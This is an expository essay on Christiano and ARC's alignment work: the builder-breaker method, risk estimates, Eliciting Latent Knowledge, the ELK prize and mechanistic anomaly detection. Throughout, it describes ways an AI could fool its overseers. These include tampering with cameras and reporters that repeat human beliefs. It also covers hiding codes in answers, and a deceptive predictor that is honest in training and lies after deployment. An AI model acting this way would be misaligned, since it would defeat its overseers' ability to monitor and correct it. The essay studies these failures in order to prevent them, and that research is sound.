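Christiano thought that experts don't expect a security proof to cover every attack. As a test, he suggested comparing a published security proof for SSH, the protocol people use to log in to remote computers, with a modern implementation to see whether the proof leaves out any important attack. After skimming the paper, he guessed that people already knew of such an attack. If they didn't, he thought an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort, and that nobody had bothered because the field didn't much care. If he was right, the proofs mostly failed where people already knew they might. Wei Dai's lesson would be stronger if the successful attacks had surprised the experts.

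Wei Dai also asked whether Christiano would want the equivalent of a security proof before letting an algorithm become potentially superintelligent. Christiano did not expect a full proof of safety, but he wanted proofs of whichever key properties could be proved, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key claim were wrong. He also wanted developers to test the system on inputs designed to make it misbehave, and to change its training as harmfully as they could without invalidating the argument for its safety.

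Someone who shares Wei Dai's pessimism has no reason to prefer a laxer standard than ARC's. If anything, the record of security proofs suggests that an algorithm with no known failure story still isn't safe enough to rely on, and that years of fruitless search for such a story are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

### Whether theoretical problems get solved

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm would surely be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. He replied that in almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science, it is surprisingly often possible either to solve a problem or to get a clear picture of why nobody can. P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, is an exception, but even there theorists have learned a good deal about why a proof is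 hard to find.

A commenter noted that Nancy Lynch, who studies distributed computing, gives similar advice about impossibility proofs. She and her colleagues often alternated between trying to prove a task impossible and looking for an algorithm for it, switching whenever they got stuck, because a task that looks impossible may be possible.

A point Christiano made a year later weakens the generalisation. Among his points of agreement with Yudkowsky, he wrote that researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look tractable or only just out of reach, whereas people chose alignment because it is important, and nobody has made sure that it is soluble. Mathematicians' high success rate on problems they picked partly for tractability is therefore weaker evidence about alignment. In 2021 he had worried more that the problem is imprecise, though he felt that people were groping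 towards a precise version.

He also had other reasons for optimism. Ten years earlier he had felt almost hopeless about the project, and he believed his thinking had advanced a lot since. He noted too that modern machine learning runs largely on simple algorithms that look good in theory and keep working at larger scales, so an alignment algorithm might do the same.

A commenter called Ofer offered a failure story that applies to every competitive scheme that relies on AI helpers. The first helper has to be useful enough to help people build or check safe models, but weak enough that it is clearly harmless or that people can check it without other helpers. In Ofer's story no such model exists, so at some point the developers train a dangerous helper and have no way to detect the danger. He suggested that evolution followed this pattern. The first mammal was harmless but couldn't have done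 safety research, humans may be useful for it but aren't harmless, and no creature in between seems to have been both useful and harmless. Evolution wasn't trying to produce one, but Ofer pointed out that developers don't know how to look for such a model either.

A story like this doesn't have to end the search, because Christiano's procedure lets the builder explicitly assume that useful, checkable helpers will exist and then defend that assumption. In 2022 he believed something close to this: that AI systems would meaningfully speed up alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. But that is a claim about how AI will develop, and the worst-case method is meant to avoid relying on such claims. Each such assumption makes a solution easier to find but less robust.

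### How likely Christiano thought failure was

Christiano's probabilities are easy to misread because they refer to different things. The 2021 figures below come from *My research methodology* and the interview with Filan. The 2023 figures come from a list he published in April 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces. In that list, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

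| Year | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–50% | Finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story |
| 2021 | About 50% | No big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work matters |
| 2021 | 10–20% | The share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI, allowing for the chance of success |
| 2023 | 22% | An AI takeover |
| 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI (11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war) |
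| 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI (22% takeover, 9% other extinction, 15% other ways) |

The two probabilities about theory don't quite fit together. Christiano also wrote that if the search for a strategy failed, it would probably still identify some hard cases where misalignment seems inevitable. That puts the chance of finding a strategy or a hard case above 60%, but he gave only about 50% to any big theoretical insight. Either a hard case doesn't count as a big insight, or the numbers are too rough to compare this way. He later said that his estimates changed from day to day and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure.

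In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported Christiano's remark on a podcast that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after" AI reaches human level. This is close to the 46% in the table, but more than half of that 46% involves no AI takeover. That part includes people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of very rapid change. The only figure Christiano tied to his own job was the 15% chance he gave to a takeover by AI systems that humans had built. The remaining 7% of the takeover figure came from smarter systems that those AIs might build later.

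He thought the 15% would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, so he expected people's efforts to prevent most of the risk. But when asked how much of his optimism came from research he expected ARC to produce, he said his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. He was simply unsure how hard the problem was. For example, he did not know whether deceptive models would arise, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly.

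Christiano had told Yudkowsky much the same in 2021. He said better alignment theory might remove 25–50% of the total risk, which is separate from his 25–50% chance of finding a strategy. But they disagreed about the odds mostly because Christiano thought "winging it" was much more likely to work for long enough, with developers getting by on improvised fixes until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he similarly estimated that a good theoretical picture, along with better-prepared people and more information, might cut the expected loss from 10% to 5%. If one extra person contributed a thousandth of that reduction, they would improve the future by one part in 20,000, which Christiano called "a good deal".

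Even if improvised fixes nearly suffice in the likely cases, a researcher who expects success overall can do more good by preparing for worse cases. This is partly because research makes the most difference when success is uncertain. In 2022 Christiano recommended trying to raise the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Research that raises the log odds by a small amount δ raises p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 50% but only about 0.01δ when p is 99% or 1%.

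The same formula counts against preparing only for situations so bad that almost nothing would help. ARC's standard avoids this problem if a worst-case algorithm exists, because that algorithm would also work in the middling cases. If none exists, ARC may have spent its effort on the cases where it made the least difference.

### Feedback and investment: the exchange with Conjecture

The need for an algorithm that looks right on paper depends on how much developers can learn by trial and error and how much they will spend. Christiano argued about both with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in a Slack conversation in December 2022.

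Christiano predicted that developers would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks seemed significant but subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In a typical scenario that ends badly, he expected a delay of one to two years. Alfour predicted 1–5%, and thought that little of it would help, because funders find it very hard to tell good alignment work from bad.

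They also disagreed about feedback. Alfour argued that people are bad at breaking down abstract concepts such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" without a lot of quantitative feedback, and bad at agreeing about them. He also feared abrupt changes in how AI systems represent information. If developers train a model not to represent a forbidden idea in the places their tools inspect, the model may learn to represent it elsewhere.

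Christiano suggested that developers could deliberately produce that change in a weaker model and study it in advance. He thought they could almost certainly do this for reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in ways its developers did not intend. They could also measure whether a remedy worked in a way that should carry over to an attempted takeover. For models that behave well only to serve their own long-term aims, he put the chance that developers could study the problem in advance, if it arose at all, at more than 50%.

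These answers weaken the case for his own standard. If developers can safely reproduce most failures in weak models, they can fix them as they appear, and need worst-case theory mainly for models whose deception never shows up in the laboratory. Alfour's pessimism weakens the case for ARC's version of theory, although it looks more favourable to theory in general. If people reason badly about abstract concepts without quantitative feedback, so will a builder and a breaker arguing at a whiteboard.

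Much of the conversation was about using AI to help people supervise AI. Alfour imagined a system that learns to plan years ahead and proposes something whose harm its supervisors can't foresee. Christiano replied that the supervising system could be part of the same network and learn from the same data, so whatever allowed the planner to look years ahead should also help the supervisor. He said his own work focused on cases where this fails because the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences that the supervisor doesn't use when it answers people's questions.

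## Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 and 2022: the method applied

In Christiano's failure stories from early 2021, an AI could predict what hacked cameras would show while the people watching the footage noticed nothing wrong. ARC made this a separate research problem in December 2021 in its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report facts that it uses to make its predictions but that its visible outputs don't show. They called the problem ELK for short and worked on it with the builder-breaker method.

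### The vault and the reporter

In the report's example, a developer keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI runs it. Like the AI in Christiano's earlier example, it has a predictor that forecasts what the camera would show after a proposed series of actions, and a planner that searches for the actions whose predicted video people would rate best.

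Many of the possible plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. Christiano and his co-authors thought it sensible to add more cameras but did not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan could defeat them all, so the developer would have to keep improving the sensors to keep up with the AI's plans. Sending a guard to look at the diamond only adds another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

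But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its computation must reflect the theft. The proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, people can reject any plan for which the answer is "no", even if they don't know how the theft would work.

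The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault and tampers with the sensors only in obvious ways, so people can tell what happened and label the answers correctly. The developer hopes the reporter will also be honest about harder cases. "Eliciting latent knowledge" describes this as plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and the most natural way to answer may be to report it.

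### Two reporters with the same score

To attack this strategy, the breaker has to say how the predictor works. The report uses a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for a fact about the world and arrows show which facts depend on which. These facts can be as broad as the diamond's location or as detailed as the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions, and computes probabilities for all the other nodes, including those for the later footage.

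People also have a Bayes net, but its nodes differ from the predictor's. The predictor might have a node for what is at each point (x, y, z) in space, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

ARC wants training to produce the **direct translator**. This reporter goes through the predictor's points, finds the diamond and converts its coordinates into one of the person's values, so its answers say what the predictor knows. Training might instead produce the **human simulator**, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The two differ only when the footage is misleading:

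| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label only the first two cases, so only those belong in the training data. Both reporters have zero loss on those cases, so the data does not determine which one gradient descent will find. If someone labels a faked video, they will label it "yes", and training will favour the human simulator. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski sees this as one example of a very general problem: feedback that fits the intended lesson also fits an exact model of whoever gives the feedback.

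Christiano had already answered the objection that real networks are messier than this. He and his colleagues add that they found similar counterexamples in all of the several other simple test cases they tried. They thought a messier predictor might delay the failure without preventing it. As an oversimplified example, a method that works on tidy predictors with up to 10⁹ parameters might work on messy ones with up to 10¹².

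### Better training data

The builder next proposes getting the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and says the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

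The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which reasons like a person who has had time to check all 100 flaws. It finds flaw 9 and agrees with the operator's labels. It still misses attacks that depend on something no human knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts memory under apparently harmless conditions. The direct translator would report such an attack, but the operator can't deliberately create examples for the training data.

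The builder therefore gives the operator AI assistants, trained by amplification or debate, to expand what people understand. The authors assume that these assistants are safe and honest, and object only to the amount of computation required. As in Christiano's earlier story about amplification, people and their assistants might need far more computation to work something out than gradient descent needed to learn it. The report's example is a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. A competitive method can use only a limited amount of computation, and the human simulator will miss any attack that relies on what people still don't understand when that limit is reached.

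The builder's last attempt at better data is imitative generalisation, in which people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. It fails because the best model may have no node for a diamond, which is the reason Christiano gave in his story about a model that represents the world as atoms. The report still offers some hope with a thought experiment in which aliens give people the program that simulates our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that program, but perhaps only a few years to find themselves in it once they had it, and the right match might be obvious when they saw it. However, the builder needs a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, and nobody had one.

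### Penalties on the reporter

None of these datasets separated the two reporters, so the builder turned to how they work internally. Training now minimises

error on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. Neither reporter makes errors on the labelled questions, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

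**Complexity.** The direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only to define human concepts in terms of the predictor's nodes, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The builder therefore penalises complexity, for example by penalising the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The report's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator needs only the rules for how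 objects behave, so it grows more slowly and is simpler if the objects are big enough.

Penalizing computation time could favor the direct translator, which might only have to look up an answer, while the human simulator has to work through a person's whole view of the situation to answer a single question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and most answers depend on many of them, looking up an answer is slow too.

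The builder can reply that the direct translator reuses inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own, which can be extremely hard. For instance, nobody can feasibly work out the original text of a well-encrypted message. But neither reporter could decrypt such a message, and the builder needs questions that are hard for the human simulator but easy for the direct translator. ARC had no recipe for producing such questions. It could not rule out that someone would find one, and considered this approach much more hopeful than the earlier attempts.

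**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor computes the later footage last, so a reporter that needs this footage before it can answer is suspect. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for all the computation that produces the values it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen will rip.

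The breaker imagines a more careful robber, who first makes sure that no human will ever find out and steals the diamond only if this works. After the tampering, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether they will be right. A bad reporter can therefore answer "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It finishes before the honest reporter and gets a smaller penalty.

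The builder penalises reporters that work with many predictors. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it detects a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, it will produce gibberish when someone rearranges the nodes. The human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with many predictors and incurs the penalty.

The breaker adds a check to the human simulator that makes it give nonsense answers unless the predictor is the expected one. Storing a description of the expected predictor would make the reporter more complex, but the description may be short, just as a few physical laws can govern any number of atoms.

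The builder's final penalty depends on how consistent a reporter's answers are across many different situations. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber, and some plans involve a pattern of memory use that gives a 49% chance of corrupting the camera. People can see this pattern but don't know that it matters, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%. Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. When it does, a person would think tampering and a successful defence about equally likely, and would almost never believe that both had happened.

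Over all these plans, the human simulator therefore gives tampering and a safe diamond a probability of about 25% each, with almost no overlap. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives tampering 49% and a safe diamond 1%, with an overlap of about 0.5%, as independence predicts. Penalising the human simulator's departure from independence would favour the direct translator.

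But a bad reporter could detect such patterns in its own answers and correct them. ARC suspected that there is always a way to cheat, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. It also thought that in some possible worlds cheating would take less computation than honest translation. It called this argument "very far from watertight".

The breaker had found a counterexample to every strategy, but the counterexamples had become less and less convincing. The researchers had first thought the hard part would be finding any loss that prefers the direct translator. By the end, they were unsure whether the problem had a fundamental difficulty or only many technical ones. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

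### What counts as success, and what the report assumes away

Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a solution if it needs about as much computation as ordinary training and produces a model that:

- runs about as fast as the unaligned model;
- does about as well at the original task;
- never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

The researchers had no formal definition of knowledge and didn't expect one before someone solved the problem. They relied on informal signs that a model knows a fact, such as a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves its predictions. They argued that this vagueness was not yet a problem, because every existing strategy failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

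*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also restricts the problem to plain questions about concepts people already have. In one example, tiny machines in Bob's brain have influenced what he says. If Alice asks him for a random number and he says "seven", the reporter may attribute this to chance, since people expect no further explanation. If she asks for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", the reporter would be plainly wrong to say he remembered it from school. The report suggests that this narrow version might be enough for safety, because an AI that keeps people safe and gives them time to think can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

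"Eliciting latent knowledge" makes the builder's job easier by assuming that labels contain no errors, that AI assistants are honest and that everyone shares one model of the world. With a billion training examples, error-free labels require an error rate below about one in a billion. The report suggests using AI critics to point out possible mistakes and discarding examples with a suspiciously large influence, but leaves the details for later.

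ARC also mostly set aside predictors that train or optimise further models inside themselves. It did not know whether the problem it had concentrated on, matching an AI's model of the world to a human's, made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. The breaker's victories are more impressive because the strategies failed even under these generous assumptions, but a strategy that succeeded under them would still have needed much more work.

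### The ELK prize

At the start of 2022, ARC invited other people to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. Entrants could win without solving ELK if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat their proposal.

ARC listed possible conditions under which a strategy had to work. For example, direct translation might take arbitrarily more computation than human simulation, a huge predictor might have a short description, and people might never be able to discover the tampering. The top prize was for a proposal that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea. ARC warned entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough.

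The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards from 30 proposals sent before 14 January. Sam Marks won the largest, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later became ARC's executive director, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another.

ARC received 197 proposals in all. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

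Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. When a faked video and a genuine one look identical, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers without making them true, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. ARC gave the best of these proposals only honourable mentions because its existing counterexamples already covered them.

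A popular improvement was to reward answers that help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state, since random answers would seem useless for this. The breaker first responded that a reporter can hide a code in its choice of words, so entrants limited the possible answers and checked them for consistency. The breaker then pointed to facts that can't be determined from the footage, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The reporter can make these up and use them as a code. Banning irrelevant questions would not be enough, because once tampering is possible, many relevant facts can't be determined from the footage either.

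Marks proposed requiring continuity. A robber might put up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The last attempt is almost the same as the one before, yet the human simulator abruptly changes its answer from "no" to "yes". A penalty for sudden changes should therefore catch it. However, the penalty depends on measuring how much the world has changed, and comparing the predictor's internal states may not measure this correctly. A predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, in which case adding the word "not" to one of them would barely change its state even though the the world it describes would be very different.

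Demski proposed an experiment on the predictor. Developers make the smallest change to its internal state that alters the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later computation, and check whether the other answers change plausibly. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter uses one part of the state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human as usual. If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as describing a hypothetical situation and simulates what a human would say about that situation. The smallest change is then to alter the signal, and all the resulting answers look plausible.

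Other entrants suggested starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions, then making it more capable in small steps and updating the reporter each time. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC replied that a predictor might acquire a new way of making predictions that has little influence at first. The direct translator would have to learn to translate it from scratch, and adding a human simulator for that part might be simpler.

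All these counterexamples rely on ARC's premise that human simulation can be arbitrarily simpler and faster than direct translation. Under that premise, a bad reporter can do the extra reasoning needed to pass the builder's test and still be simpler and faster than a direct translator. The exception would be a test that no amount of reasoning about people can pass, and no entrant found one.

Some of the counterexamples were weaker than others. One group of entrants wanted to compress the predictor's state into a form that could answer questions but not reveal what people would believe. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that simulates people, though ARC was not sure that anyone could compute it. The proposal still fails under the worst-case standard, because the builder has to give a reason why such a compressor is impossible.

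ARC's later *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. The approach that had excited ARC most, though it was one of the vaguest, was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because it exposes structure already in the predictor, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. Someone who could trace those reasons might be able to tell the two reporters apart. In a simple case, one neuron might represent a diamond in the room at 10 minutes and another a diamond at 11 minutes, and a strong connection between them would explain why diamonds stay put. ARC could not say in general what a "reason" was, and its work on heuristic explanations started from that question.

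### Whether the failures would happen in practice

The main criticism of this research is that a strategy which fails on paper might work on real models. ARC wrote in its contest rules that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". If the most natural way for a network to answer questions is to translate what it already represents, training on easy questions may be all that developers need.

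Alex Turner had a similar complaint about the builder-breaker game in general. In his comments on Demski's essay, he also suggested an experiment on a network trained by imitation, which would locate the concepts that drive the network's decisions and then see which of those concepts are reinforced by later rewards.

Christiano and colleagues had anticipated this kind of criticism. They thought that optimists about alignment usually assume either that ELK will be easy, or that developers can get by with weaker AI systems that people can supervise until those systems help find a better solution. They argued that theory is useful in both cases, because experimenters can use counterexamples to work out what to look for and can turn to a list of other strategies if the first one fails. They also worried that experiments on ELK would become straightforward only shortly before developers urgently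 needed the answer.

This is a good argument for doing theory alongside experiments, but not for discarding the simple strategy. Neither the report nor the contest provides evidence about how often training would produce a human simulator.

In an emergency, with a powerful AI and little time to prepare, ARC would still have trained many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejected any plan if even one of them reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong will most likely give the answer a deceived human would give, so a single alarming answer deserves more weight than many reassuring ones. ARC thought this might well work for straightforward predictors but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to carry out their own optimisation.

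EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has since studied the problem empirically. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that researchers who want to know what information a network contains most often ask the model what it thinks in some form, which can be reasonable in some contexts. Researchers can test this approach on hard questions whose answers they know but which the people labelling the training data would get wrong. They can train a reporter on easy questions alone, then see whether its answers to the hard ones match the truth or the labellers' mistakes. Good results would support the simple strategy for models like those tested but would not meet ARC's standard, because a future predictor might represent the world in a way that is much harder to translate.

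## Heuristic explanations and anomaly detection, 2022 to 2024

During 2022 ARC dropped most of its strategies for ELK and worked almost entirely on the vaguest one, which was to look for the reasons a model's outputs are consistent. The others had mostly tried to reward an honest reporter, and the breaker had found a counterexample to each. In the remaining strategy, developers examine the predictor directly. If they can formally explain why it usually predicts footage of a safe diamond, they can check whether a new prediction of such footage has the same explanation.

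Christiano set out this plan on 25 November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, and added three more posts in the following weeks. One of them, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, divides the plan into three tasks: defining "explanation", finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether an explanation covers a particular case. Christiano expected significant progress on the first and third tasks within six months. He had no simple argument that anyone could find the explanations, and considered this the main technical risk.

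He anticipated the complaint that ARC was playing a "shell game", moving the whole difficulty of alignment into the search for explanations. His main answer was that the search would at least be a well-posed problem once somebody had defined what counts as an explanation, whereas people usually struggle to define what they want from an aligned AI. This answer depends on ARC completing the definition.

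### The normal reason for a prediction

ARC wanted to explain the predictor's steady image of a diamond by referring only to the model's weights and its inputs. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same from one frame to the next. It is also true that the image is steady because developers trained the predictor to match reality, where diamonds stay put, but this doesn't help anyone recognise a fake.

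If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms did change. It also fails if the robber feeds a recording to the camera. Christiano argued that it fails even for a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the robber made a huge disturbance and engineered it to leave the same arrangement.

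ARC calls the general technique mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f(x) be some property of a model's output on input x, such as whether the predicted footage shows a diamond. Developers have an explanation of how f varies around its average on a set of trusted inputs. Given a new input x*, they compare f(x*) with that average and ask how much of the difference the explanation accounts for.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process a strange photograph normally or an ordinary one abnormally. Developers could instead look for unusual activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman pointed out two weaknesses of doing this naively. The naive method treats every direction in the space of activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It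 can also miss an anomaly that shows up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them. Neyman hoped that a formal explanation of the model's good performance would identify the features that matter, so that developers could look for outliers among those.

The technique might also catch a deceptive model. Christiano imagines a video predictor that wants to maximise the number of paperclips. In training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, but after deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. It may use the same parts of its network both times, but in training its decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos. An explanation that includes this fixed decision would not cover the false answers. Developers could then shut the system down and retrain it, unless even a temporary shutdown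 would be catastrophic or nobody could work out the right answer to use in retraining.

### A worked example with gliders

The strategy is easiest to follow in the Game of Life, the grid of cells that ARC had used in its ELK report. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. In ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists can't see the grid and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists observe this on 0.01% of timesteps, 100 times as often.

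They train a model that reproduces the pattern. It fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules of the game for 1,000 steps. To explain the pattern, somebody might first treat all cells as independent, but then the sensors would be independent too. A better argument describes a sequence of events:

1. The random starting cells contain a glider, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
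2. Nothing gets in its way, which is fairly likely.
3. The rules then carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

This argument predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is less than half the observed rate but 40 times what coincidence would produce. The scientists can use the argument to detect anomalies. When both sensors fire on a new run, a program checks inside the model whether a glider formed and whether its path was clear. If either answer is no, the program flags the run as a coincidence or the result of another mechanism. In this small case a person could read the argument and learn what a glider is, but a large network's explanation might be far too long to read, so ARC wanted a procedure that would work without anyone understanding the explanation.

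A realistic explanation would include several mechanisms. Another pattern, called an acorn, might occasionally set off both sensors, and in the vault a complete explanation of the reassuring footage would include a small probability of tampering. Nobody would have labelled these mechanisms good or bad. ARC therefore proposed a threshold, ε, larger than the share of the training behaviour that could be due to bad mechanisms. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour counts as "plausibly good". If even one plausibly good part fails to cover the new case, the program raises an alarm.

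For example, suppose the diamond looks safe in training because nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), because a defence stops the robber (9.9%), or because of tampering (0.1%). With ε at 1%, a plausibly good explanation can omit tampering, so the program flags tampering. No such explanation can omit the defence, because the other two mechanisms account for only 90.1% of cases. The program therefore accepts a new case in which a defence works.

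### The failure stories against ARC's own proposal

The example depends on training data with plenty of successful defences. If defences account for only 0.01% of the behaviour and tampering still accounts for 0.1%, any ε large enough to omit tampering also lets the program omit the defence. It then flags the AI's new way of protecting the diamond just as it would flag a theft. Likewise, a machine in the Game of Life that produces gliders would trigger the alarm, although the scientists would want to call them gliders.

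Christiano accepted that this was a serious problem for ELK, where developers want the AI to find new ways of achieving good results. It matters less for detecting deception, where they might be content to give every unusual case extra scrutiny.

He proposed a repair that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both give normal readings if the diamond has been successfully defended, or if the robber has faked each reading. The program considers only explanations that account for each reading separately in the new case, and checks whether they must also account for the agreement between them. If the diamond was defended, they must, because the training data already requires them to include the link from a safe diamond to agreeing sensors. If the robber tampered with the sensors, an explanation can include the two faked readings but leave out their common origin,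 so the agreement remains unexplained and the program raises the alarm. ARC was unsure whether this repair would work, and mostly put it aside until it had a better definition of explanation.

In another failure story, the detector is useless because it flags everything. Someone picks a fact about the new case that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live cells far from the sensors, and splits the glider argument into one version for runs with that combination and one for runs without it. The second version still covers almost all the training data but not the new run, so even an ordinary glider looks anomalous. ARC hoped to prevent this by starting from a single explanation and allowing the program only to remove parts of it, which would rule out splits based on irrelevant facts.

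The criterion also classifies some objects in surprising ways. A strawberry's colour, seeds and flavour normally occur together because it grew from a plant whose ancestors had the same traits. An atom-for-atom copy made by a machine has these properties for a different reason, so the detector would not classify it as a strawberry. Christiano first thought this was a fault and later decided it was correct. Someone who asks an AI to take them across town does not want it to kill them and create a perfect copy at the destination.

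ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the most general failure story, in which two mechanisms are different but no efficient program can tell which of them produced a given output. Christiano's closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, a computer chooses a smaller number a and divides aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For example, with n = 7 and a = 3, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3. With n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime.

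However, 561 passes for every a even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than one of those factors. Composite numbers that always pass are called Carmichael numbers. They are rare, so someone who tests random numbers might conclude that "passes the test" means "is prime". But if they ask a computer to find a multiple of 11 that is greater than 11 and passes the test, it will return a Carmichael number, because no prime meets those conditions.

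In the same way, an AI's predictor might forecast footage of happy people both when people are happy and when someone has tampered with the cameras. If tampering is easier than making people happy, a search for plans that lead to good footage will select tampering. Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians found them only in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test. Christiano saw no automatic way to derive a better test from the weaker one. Gradient descent might therefore find such a predictor without being able to find a program that recognises tampering.

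He knew of no case in which two mechanisms were clearly different but nobody knew how to tell them apart. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It would be remarkable for such a claim to hold for every possible computation, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it while nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms".

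If the claim is false, other approaches besides anomaly detection also face problems. The ELK strategies tried to give honest reporters the lowest loss, but that doesn't help if gradient descent can't find one. Interpretability research has the same difficulty if no efficient procedure can recognise tampering. Developers would have to rely on something else, such as making sensors so hard to corrupt that achieving the real goal is easier. Christiano disliked the idea of the most capable AIs wanting to tamper and only a favourable balance of power preventing them.

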